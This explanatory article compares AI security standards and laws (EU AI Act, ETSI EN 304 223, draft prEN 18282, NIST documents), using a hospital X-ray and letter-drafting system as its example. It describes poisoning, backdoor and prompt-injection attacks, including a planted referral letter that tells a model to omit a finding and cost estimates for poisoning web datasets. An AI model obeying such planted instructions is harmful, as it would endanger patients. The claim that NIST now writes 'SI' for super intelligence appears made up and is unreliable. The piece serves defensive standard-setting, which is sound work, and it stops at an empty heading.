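# Security standards for AI systems: requirements on data, models and robustness to attack

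## What does a security standard for AI systems have to cover?

A security standard for AI systems is a published document that sets out what developers and operators must do, or what their systems must achieve, to make those systems hard to sabotage, steal or extract secrets from. Much of its content would suit any software, such as requirements for access control, updates and incident planning. AI differs from other software in its use of machine learning, the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them, covers most of the threats that an AI standard has to add to those for ordinary software.

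### How a model comes to do what it does

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. To build one for X-rays, developers do not write rules for telling a healthy lung from a diseased one. They take a general formula with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights, and collect training data: images, each with the correct answer attached as a label. A training algorithm runs the formula over these examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the answers move away from the labels) and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. Writing $f_w(x)$ for the output on input $x$ with weights $w$, training looks for the $w$ that makes

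$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small, where the $x_i$ are the $n$ training inputs, the $y_i$ their labels and $L$ the loss. The formula together with its final weights is the model. In use the weights normally stay fixed: new input data $x$ goes in, and $f_w(x)$ comes out.

Developers train a language model in much the same way, with a passage of text as the input and the next word or word fragment as the "label". They then fine-tune the model, meaning they continue training it on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as answers that people wrote or ranked.

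The code that does all this can be correct while the system is badly wrong, because the code contains nothing about lungs. Everything the classifier has learned about lungs is in $w$, which came from the data. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a classifier that was meant to separate huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. An engineer could have read every line of that program without finding a bug. That fault was accidental, but an attacker who can choose some of the training pictures can cause the same kind of fault on purpose. Inspecting the weights directly doesn't help much either. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights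 the way they can often audit open-source code.

The formula shows roughly where an AI system can be attacked. An attacker may change the $x_i$ or the $y_i$, tamper with $w$, craft the input $x$ given to the system in use, or infer $w$ or the training examples from the outputs.

### A hospital system from data to letter

Suppose a hospital wants software to read chest X-rays and draft the letters that follow. It starts with its own archive and, because the archive has few examples of rare diseases, adds a public collection of images from the web. Radiologists' old reports supply the labels. Anyone who can contribute to the public collection can already tamper with the training data. Sometimes people who never touch the collection itself can too. Vassilev and colleagues describe datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and put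 different content there. A contractor who assigns labels can corrupt the data more easily, by assigning wrong ones.

The engineers download a model that someone else trained on general images, and fine-tune it on X-rays with open-source libraries. Whoever supplied the model may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning. An attacker could also exploit the libraries. Training uses random numbers, and one published attack manipulates only that randomness to make the finished model worse at categories the attacker chooses, which for the hospital could be pneumonia.

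The engineers next evaluate the model on images they held back from training. It scores well, but a backdoor would not lower the score because none of these images contains the trigger. The engineers then put the weights on a server, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could copy or replace the file. They may also compress the weights to run on cheaper hardware by storing each number with less precision, which is called quantisation. Researchers have built language models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful when quantised, so tests done before compression can miss harmful behaviour in the model that the hospital will run.

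Once the classifier is in service, each new X-ray travels from the scanner over the hospital network, where someone with access could alter its pixels. Partner clinics can log in, submit images and read the scores. With enough queries, a user could try to build a copy of the classifier or work out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. If that data came from a study of people with a rare disease, finding a patient's scan in it would reveal their diagnosis.

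The part of the system that writes letters is vulnerable in a different way. Its language model receives the classifier's finding and documents that a search program retrieves from the patient's record, such as referral letters, laboratory reports and scanned notes. People outside the hospital wrote many of these documents. The model receives them in the same stream of text as the hospital's instructions, with no separate channel to distinguish the two. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind decades of attacks on databases. A sentence in a referral letter that is phrased as an instruction may therefore change the draft, for example by making the model leave out a finding. If the model can also search other records or send messages, the damage can spread beyond one letter.

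An attacker positioned between the model and the record system could also change the output itself, a risk that McGraw and colleagues include in their top ten. The hospital also plans to retrain the model every month on cases that its doctors have corrected, so data from its use will flow back into the training data. This loop has more precedent for poisoning than any other part of the system. Vassilev and colleagues give three documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down within a day of its release in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter, and the malware service VirusTotal. All three attacks relied on a model that kept learning from what the public sent it. Three cases are few, and a successful backdoor may never be discovered, but they are a reason to treat each retraining as a new security decision.

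### The attack classes

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and the NIST taxonomy is organized in the same way. The attacker's goal may be to make the system useless (an availability attack), to make it give wrong outputs (an integrity attack), or to extract information (a privacy attack). Privacy here covers secrets about the model as well as about people. With systems that generate text or images, the goal may also be misuse, which means getting the system to produce something its owner has tried to prevent.

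An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything including the weights, to black-box, where the attacker can do little more than send queries. Gray-box covers the range between them. White-box attackers are not especially common in practice, but researchers assume them to test against the worst case and because an attacker who doesn't know the weights now may obtain them later. Access is separate from knowledge. An attacker may control the training data, the labels, the training code, the model, the input, or a document that the model will read, or may only be able to send queries.

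| Attack | What it acts on | Goal | Access and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Lower accuracy overall, or wrong outputs on chosen cases | Control of some training data; crude versions need little knowledge of the model |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Wrong output only when the trigger appears | Control of training data and of a later input; a supplier can plant one through the model or the training code |
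| Model poisoning | Training or the supplied model | As for data poisoning or a backdoor | Control of the weights |
| Theft or replacement of the weights file | Stored model | A copy, or a substitute under the attacker's control | Access to the server |
| Evasion | Model in use | Wrong output on a crafted input | Control of the input; the weights help, but queries can be enough |
| Prompt injection | Model in use | Departure from the intended task | Control of text that the model processes, as its user or through a document |
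| Model extraction | Model in use | Details of the weights, or a working imitation | Queries |
| Membership inference | Model in use | Whether a given record was in the training data | Usually queries; some attacks also use the weights |

The row for the stored model, which sits between training and use, has no counterpart in NIST's list. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those at training time and those at deployment, and leave attacks on the underlying computing platform to conventional cybersecurity. That boundary is sensible for a survey of machine-learning research, but a standard cannot adopt it, because someone with the server password can steal the hospital's model just as completely as someone who sends it ten thousand carefully chosen queries.

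More sophisticated attacks are not necessarily more likely. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to get past the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A requirement to withstand the mathematically strongest small change to an input might not cover these simpler edits.

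### What a standard can demand

Standards bodies use specific verbs to show how binding each provision is. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, advises drafters to use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. According to IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, conforming to a standard means following every "shall" without deviation. ISO/IEC (2004) uses "should" for a course of action that is preferred but not necessarily required. KANBrief (2015) urges committees to choose these verbs carefully, since a poor choice leaves a standard's users unsure which provisions bind them.

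The difference between a requirement ("shall") and a recommendation ("should") matters in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the document as minimum requirements for the whole life cycle of an AI system. Developers who use public training data "shall" document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. They "should" also record the details that would make this record useful after an attack, such as the address of each page and the time of download. The hospital could therefore write down the name of the public X-ray collection and the purpose it served, arguably meet the requirement, and still be unable to find out whether a particular poisoned page was in its training set.

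Guidance, unlike a standard, sets no requirements that anyone can fail. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) is meant to help engineers and managers make informed choices about their own case, and it explicitly offers no checklist or way to grade a system. ETSI's rules allow requirements in its standards and specifications but forbid even the wording of a requirement in its technical reports and guides.

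Process requirements concern what people do, such as keeping records, running tests and training staff, while property requirements concern the system itself. A property requirement is measurable if a stated procedure yields a pass or a fail, as with "The classifier shall label at least 90% of this test set correctly". ETSI also requires developers and operators to design and implement AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This clause is worded as a property requirement, but it doesn't specify which attacks, any limit on the attacker, or what rate of failure would count as withstanding. A companion specification covers assessment, but any numerical threshold would have to come from outside the requirement.

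### Three groups of requirements and three tests

Security requirements specific to AI fall into three groups. Data requirements cover where training data come from, who can change them, and what inputs the system accepts in use. Model requirements cover the secrecy and integrity of the weights and what an outsider can learn from the model's answers. Robustness requirements cover how the system behaves when an attacker crafts the data it receives.

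Any proposed requirement, in any group, can be judged by three questions: whether a competent developer can meet it, whether an assessor can check that the developer has met it, and whether meeting it stops the attack. A requirement can easily do well on two of these and fail on the third. The question about checking has some institutional support. ISO/IEC (2021) lists verifiability among the principles for drafting a standard, and a draft standard on the subject, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO 17007*, aims at documents that permit "reliable demonstration of compliance". Drafting rules cannot establish whether a requirement stops an attack, which has to be tested by experiment.

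The hospital can keep a record of its data sources, and an assessor can read it and compare a sample of entries with the files. The record does not keep poisoned images out, but it lets the hospital trace the damage later. ETSI notes in the clause itself that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". A stricter rule, that training data shall contain no poisoned examples, would stop data poisoning if developers complied, but no developer could promise compliance and no assessor could confirm it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

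At least one requirement for protecting models is easy to meet and to check. ETSI requires developers who pass model components to others to release cryptographic hashes, short values that change if anyone alters the file. The hospital computes the hash of the model it downloaded and compares it with the published one. If the published hash is genuine, this catches a swap in transit, but not a backdoor that the supplier planted before publishing the hash. Limits on the number of queries are also simple to impose and inspect, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round them.

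Checking is the hardest part of a robustness requirement. Suppose the hospital's supplier reports that the classifier resisted every attack in a standard test suite. That is some evidence of robustness, but rather weak evidence that the classifier would resist an attacker who has studied it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team broke 13 published defences against evasion, all of which had been evaluated, by using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Some methods have better support, including training on crafted inputs with their correct labels, but they usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A hospital may reasonably hesitate to miss more tumours in routine use in order to resist an attack that may never come.

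A direct requirement looks even worse for prompt injection, since current defences do not protect fully against all known techniques. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume the attack can succeed and limit the damage. An ETSI clause fits this approach, as it requires that an AI system receive only the permissions on other systems that its function needs. The hospital can meet that requirement by letting the letter-writing model open only the current patient's record, and an assessor can check this by reading the access settings and trying a forbidden request. A malicious referral letter could still spoil that patient's draft, so a doctor would have to check the draft against the record before signing. The letter could not bring in another patient's test results, because the model would have no access to them.

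## Which standards and laws already set such requirements?

The European Union has adopted security requirements for some AI systems, but they do not apply yet. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main technical duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment or biometrics, and systems that are part of products covered by EU safety law. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system (or has one developed) and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that builds an X-ray classifier for its own use is therefore a provider.

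### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 5 of Article 15, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how a system is used, what it outputs or how well it works. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws.

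Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components, such as the general image model that the hospital downloaded. Membership inference and model extraction count as confidentiality attacks. The general rule does not clearly cover them, because a partner clinic that copies the classifier by querying it alters nothing.

Article 15 does not list prompt injection. A referral letter that makes the language model leave out a finding is arguably an input designed to cause a mistake, so a lawyer could classify it as model evasion. The list does include "model flaws", which is odd because a flaw is something an attacker exploits, not an attack, and Article 15 does not define the term.

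Article 15 requires defences against specific attacks only "where appropriate", so a provider with no defence against membership inference is not automatically in breach, as the system may not have needed one. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the Article does not require them to declare how well a system resists attack. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity by name. Article 15 does not specify how much resistance is enough, so assessors have to rely largely on the standards that support it.

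The word "robustness" can also mislead. In paragraph 4 of the Article, it means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers use the word for both kinds of resilience. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes their work as dealing with unwanted changes in a model's outputs, whether or not the cause is adversarial. If a supplier tells the hospital that its classifier passed "robustness tests", those tests may have involved blurred scans and a faulty scanner but no attacker.

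Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The hospital's monthly retraining comes close to this kind of learning. The rule would cover a classifier that slowly reinforces its own errors. Attacks in which an outsider slips mislabelled cases into the retraining data come under paragraph 5.

Article 55 sets separate requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These could apply to the company that made the language model used for the hospital's letters, but they would not replace the hospital's own duties for a high-risk system.

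### Article 10 and the data

Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems. Among other things, it requires providers to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. This only partly addresses data poisoning. The hospital might check whether its archive contains too few X-rays of older women and correct any shortage. But a few dozen images carrying a backdoor trigger would hardly change the proportions, so the check would miss them.

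Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. Amendments in 2026 set out the same conditions in a new Article 4a and extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Those who rely on it must limit and document access, apply state-of-the-art security measures, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Deletion protects patients but also removes material that an investigator might want to examine if someone discovered a poisoning attack two years later, so a hospital would need to plan its records with both aims in mind.

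### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. Systems for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act now have until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas calls these stand-alone systems in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Systems in products under the safety laws of Annex I have until 2 August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same two dates in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

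The law was delayed partly because the standards were late, although standards normally help companies comply with a law that already applies. The European Union explains in the preamble that providers lacked standards, other specifications and guidance, and that national authorities were not in place.

Section A of Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, so the X-ray classifier would probably get the later date if it counts as a device that needs assessment by an outside body. The model that drafts letters is the part of the hospital's system most exposed to prompt injection, and its legal status is the least clear. The amended Act defines a "safety component" as a part that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. According to the preamble, systems meant only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience have no safety function, and a drafting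 tool seems to be one of these. It could still meet the second half of the definition, because a letter that omits a suspected tumour can endanger a patient.

The Omnibus also affects which duties the hospital will have once the date arrives. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model into service before the relevant date, further units stay exempt as long as the design remains unchanged. A significant change of design brings the full duties. The preamble does not make clear whether monthly retraining, which changes the weights but perhaps not the code, counts as a change of design. Such retraining may make a considerable difference to an attacker.

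A new paragraph in Article 2 also allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Medical device law could therefore replace some of Article 15 for the classifier.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which covers products with digital elements, provides another way to comply. A high-risk system that fulfils that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers it. The maker of a recruitment program, for example, might meet the cybersecurity part this way without using a standard written for AI.

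### ETSI's baseline standard

Providers can try to show in their own way that they comply with Article 15, but following a harmonised standard is easier. This is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers and authorities can then argue about specific clauses, which is easier than arguing about what "appropriate" means.

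ETSI's baseline requirements for AI security, EN 304 223, are a European standard but not a harmonised one. ETSI first published them as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted them as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The hospital can cite the national standard in its contracts, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

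The text of EN 304 223 gives it no formal standing under the AI Act. It mentions no request from the Commission and has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's requirements. The Act appears only among the informative references, which users do not need for conformance, and in remarks that developers and operators can be "providers" or "deployers" under it. A hospital that follows EN 304 223 may gather useful evidence for an assessor, but it cannot claim a presumption of conformity on the basis of the document.

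The standard has 13 principles, spread over five phases of a system's life. For most principles, ETSI indicates who is mainly responsible. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators embed it in their infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control data permissions and data integrity.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | Operators, developers, data custodians |
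| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function | Operators, developers |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
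| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | No general indication; the provisions address operators and, in part, developers |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators |
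| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

One organisation can hold several roles, and the hospital holds all three. The people who run the public X-ray collection are also data custodians, but the hospital cannot make them follow the standard and can only decide whether to use their images.

The radiologists are end-users, who mostly receive information, though one provision also requires them to protect sensitive data. Patients should be "affected entities", but ETSI defines these as individuals and technologies that are *not* directly affected by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, the definition excludes a patient whose diagnosis depends on the scan, which looks like a drafting error.

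ETSI organises the standard by life cycle, so no chapter is devoted to a single attack. Developers and operators have to analyse threats in general, and ETSI recommends that they address data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. The introduction also mentions indirect prompt injection. The standard is not intended for academics who build systems only for research and do not plan to deploy them.

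Two companion documents explain how to use EN 304 223. TR 104 128 gives examples of implementation, and TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, gives guidance on evaluating a system against the standard's provisions. ETSI lists both as informative references, so a developer can claim to conform to EN 304 223 without using the assessment method. A buyer who wants comparable results should ask for an assessment that follows TS 104 216.

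### The draft harmonised standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is the document that could provide a presumption of conformity. It is a May 2026 draft by a working group of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The group prepared it in response to a request from the Commission, with the stated aim of supporting Article 15(5). Annex ZA sets out how the draft relates to the requirements of the Act, and EN 304 223 has no equivalent annex.

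The draft begins with a process in which the provider sets up a cybersecurity framework, determines the circumstances in which the system operates, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. Clause 10 then covers measures, and its divisions follow the Act almost word for word. It has a part for each of the five classes (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws), each with separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control.

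"Control" is the least familiar of these verbs. CEN-CENELEC defines it as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of threats or attacks over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. Suppose the hospital finds poisoned images in its archive. On an ordinary reading of the words, prevention would have meant limiting who could add images, and detection was however the hospital found the poisoned ones. Taking the classifier out of service is a response, and removing the images and retraining resolves the problem. A rule that two radiologists must read every scan in the affected category would be a control. The scheme is useful because a provider who has worked only on prevention can see that it lacks the other four kinds of measure.

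Clause 10 also has a heading for threats related to generative AI, including large language models, but without the five subdivisions. With this heading and its definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection, the draft covers more than the list in Article 15.

Clause 11 covers testing, with headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and composite and red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker. The part on adversarial testing includes a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. There is also a heading for acceptance criteria, and CEN-CENELEC says the whole document provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal.

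The introduction allows providers to replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible because defences have developed unevenly, but it means assessors must judge providers' justifications as well as their systems. CEN-CENELEC also states that nobody can eliminate all the risks and that the document does not guarantee protection against every attack.

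The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, meaning the ordinary protection of servers, networks and software. The boundary is the same as in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, and CEN-CENELEC points to other standards and established practice for what the draft leaves out. According to a note to the definition, confidentiality attacks exploit a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. An intruder who copied the hospital's weights file with a stolen password would not be exploiting any of these, so conformity with prEN 18282 alone would probably not settle whether the hospital had guarded against the intruder. An assessor would need a second standard for the server.

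The national bodies have already consulted on the draft. In Germany, the public enquiry ran from the draft's publication on 15 May 2026 until 15 July, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). After an enquiry, the committee has to deal with the comments, the members have to approve a final text, and that text has to be cited in the Official Journal before it gives a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC warns on the cover that the draft can change without notice and should not be referred to as a European standard. The first high-risk date, in December 2027, is sixteen and a half months after the end of the German enquiry. A provider who designs a system around the draft now runs a moderate risk of having to redo some of the work.

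### When is a planted document data poisoning?

The two European texts define data poisoning differently. ETSI defines it as introducing malicious data into *training datasets* to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. CEN-CENELEC's definition also covers manipulation of data used to train the model, but adds "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference means running a finished model, and retrieval means fetching documents for it to read.

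The wider wording seems to come from ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard that was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC cited it. CEN-CENELEC credits the definition to that draft and lists the changes it made, which do not include the words on retrieval. Those words fit badly with the rest of prEN 18282. Its scope clause uses the Act's wording, which defines data poisoning only as an attempt to manipulate the training data set.

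The difference affects how an attack on the hospital's letter-writing model is classified. Suppose someone plants a false referral letter in a patient's record, containing an instruction to leave out any mention of a nodule. By CEN-CENELEC's definitions, this is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has embedded instructions in data that the system later processes. It may also be data poisoning, because the letter is retrieved data. By ETSI's definitions, it cannot be data poisoning, but it fits the broader term "adversarial attack", which covers specially crafted inputs that cause errors or unintended outcomes.

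Suppose instead that the planted letter only states, falsely, that an earlier biopsy was benign, and the model then drafts a reassuring letter. This is not prompt injection, because the planted letter contains no instruction. It is doubtful that it counts as evasion either, since the model has summarised the record correctly and the record is wrong. Of the named classes, only CEN-CENELEC's broad definition of data poisoning clearly covers this attack, so a provider working from the Act's list could miss it.

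If the hospital later uses that same letter in its monthly fine-tuning, every definition agrees that the training data are poisoned.

Under the wide definition, the hospital has to protect the patient records against poisoning and presumably test them too. In EN 304 223, by contrast, the provisions on documenting training data would not cover the referral letter, although a separate provision on checking data and inputs might.

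It gives one name to two problems that need different remedies. Once the hospital deletes a false letter from the record, the next draft is free of it, but if the letter was in the training set, anything the model learned from it stays in the weights until the hospital retrains the model. The two problems also need different tests, because training a model on partly poisoned data and measuring the damage doesn't show how the model handles a false document it reads only in use. It would be clearer to keep "data poisoning" for training data, as the Act does, and add a class for documents planted in a system's sources, whether they contain instructions or only falsehoods.

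A smaller mismatch concerns crafted inputs. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared to a typical one. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which attackers had cropped or masked phishing pages, and those pages might not meet this definition. The draft's definition of model evasion has no such limit and would cover them, so a provider should plan its tests around model evasion.

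### The American documents

Security staff have noticed the confusion over terms. At a workshop in January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, listed a "lack of common taxonomy" among the overall themes of its working sessions with practitioners (*Cyber AI Profile Workshop* slides, 2026).

NIST's taxonomy is meant to supply that common language. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, and are taking comments until 18 December. The last final edition dates from March 2025. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions with tools as well as producing text, and includes a new index of such attacks. NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI". The draft should still be relevant to simpler systems, such as a hospital's X-ray classifier, because its subject is still adversarial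 machine learning and its keywords still include data poisoning, evasion and privacy breaches. The draft sets no requirements, but NIST hopes it will inform other standards and guides, so its definitions may later appear in documents that do.

The control overlays are closer to requirements. NIST has a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts a baseline from it to a particular technology or use by adding, changing or removing controls and setting their parameters. NIST has planned an overview and four overlays for AI: using and fine-tuning predictive models, adapting and using generative models, controls for developers, and agents, both single and in groups. In January 2026 the predictive overlay existed as an annotated outline. The method is to start from a use case, assess its risks with the help of the 2025 taxonomy, select controls, and look for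 gaps between these and the organisation's existing controls. The predictive overlay would be the natural starting point for the hospital's classifier.

NIST assumes that the organisation already runs the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems, and expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any software. CEN-CENELEC, by contrast, left conventional security out. The advantage of NIST's approach is that one set of controls covers both stolen passwords and poisoned images, and assessors can check those controls with existing procedures. But NIST asked participants whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI well enough, so its choice of baseline was still open to revision.

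The Cyber AI Profile is broader and less specific. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, to three areas: securing AI components, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Only the first deals with the security of AI systems themselves. The profile proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome, which addresses a complaint from security managers that they already have too much to do. In January 2026 it was a preliminary draft, with an initial public draft and a final version to follow. Commenters had asked for more on auditable testing and on systems with several agents.

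The American work was least settled on AI agents. On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information about how to secure them, including how to measure their security and constrain their access. Any answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status | Legal force | Attack classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
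| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Binding for high-risk systems | Data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law; same dates | Binding for high-risk systems | Data governance and bias, with only partial overlap with poisoning |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard since 8 December 2025; deadline for national adoption 30 September 2026 | Voluntary; no basis in its text for a presumption of conformity under the AI Act | Poisoning of training data, adversarial attacks, model inversion, membership inference; indirect prompt injection in the introduction |
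| ETSI TS 104 216 | Companion to EN 304 223 | Guidance on assessment | Those of EN 304 223 |
| prEN 18282 | Draft of May 2026; German enquiry closed 15 July 2026 | None as a draft; presumption of conformity possible after citation in the Official Journal | The five classes of Article 15(5), with poisoned retrieval data under data poisoning; threats to generative AI |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft international standard when prEN 18282 cited it | Voluntary | Includes data poisoning, apparently with retrieval data |
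| NIST SP 2400-102 | Initial public draft of 9 November 2026; comments due 18 December | None; a taxonomy | Poisoning, evasion, privacy attacks and abuse, with a focus on agents |
| NIST control overlays | In development in January 2026 | Guidance; voluntary for private organisations | Depends on the use case; draws on NIST's 2025 taxonomy |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft in January 2026 | Guidance; voluntary for private organisations | Organised by security outcome, not by attack class |

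## How should training data be sourced and verified?

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and developers download the pictures themselves. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries, and copies of the pictures would take up several hundred terabytes. Size, copyright and privacy all discourage maintainers from distributing copies. Because the websites change, two developers who use the same list a year apart may train on different pictures.

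Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how cheaply an outsider could exploit this. Website owners lease their domain names, and when one stops paying, anyone can take over the lease. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain on the list can put new pictures at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the downloader see different content. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the list.

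At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of 0.01% to 0.61% of a dataset, depending on which one, according to the paper's table; its text gives slightly higher shares. Older datasets are generally more vulnerable. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, more than 6% of the data was on expired domains. New datasets are also vulnerable because they take so long to build that some domains expire before release. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

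These shares are small, but the attack needs few pictures. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second version, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time. The replaced pictures needed suitable captions, so the relevant budget is the $1,000 the experiment assumed, not $60.

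The researchers also bought some of the lapsed domains, returned an error to every visitor, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none. The closest match was a domain squatter serving advertisements.

### Timing an edit to a snapshot

Their other attack, frontrunning poisoning, works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. If someone makes a malicious edit just before an article is copied, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page five minutes later.

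Carlini and colleagues estimated from the public edit history that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate accounts for edits made after an article is copied for a dataset and edits that volunteers undo before then. It ignores rate limits and bans, which would probably keep an attacker far below 6.5%, but an attacker may want to poison only a few articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

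Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order. If moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying takes 24 hours, a random order protects roughly $1 - 2.5/24$, or 90%, of articles. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections made by trusted moderators in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending this delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. A developer could do something similar without waiting for Wikipedia, by comparing a snapshot with the public edit history and dropping text that editors removed soon afterwards. Neither method would catch an edit that looks right to human readers.

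### What a hash can check

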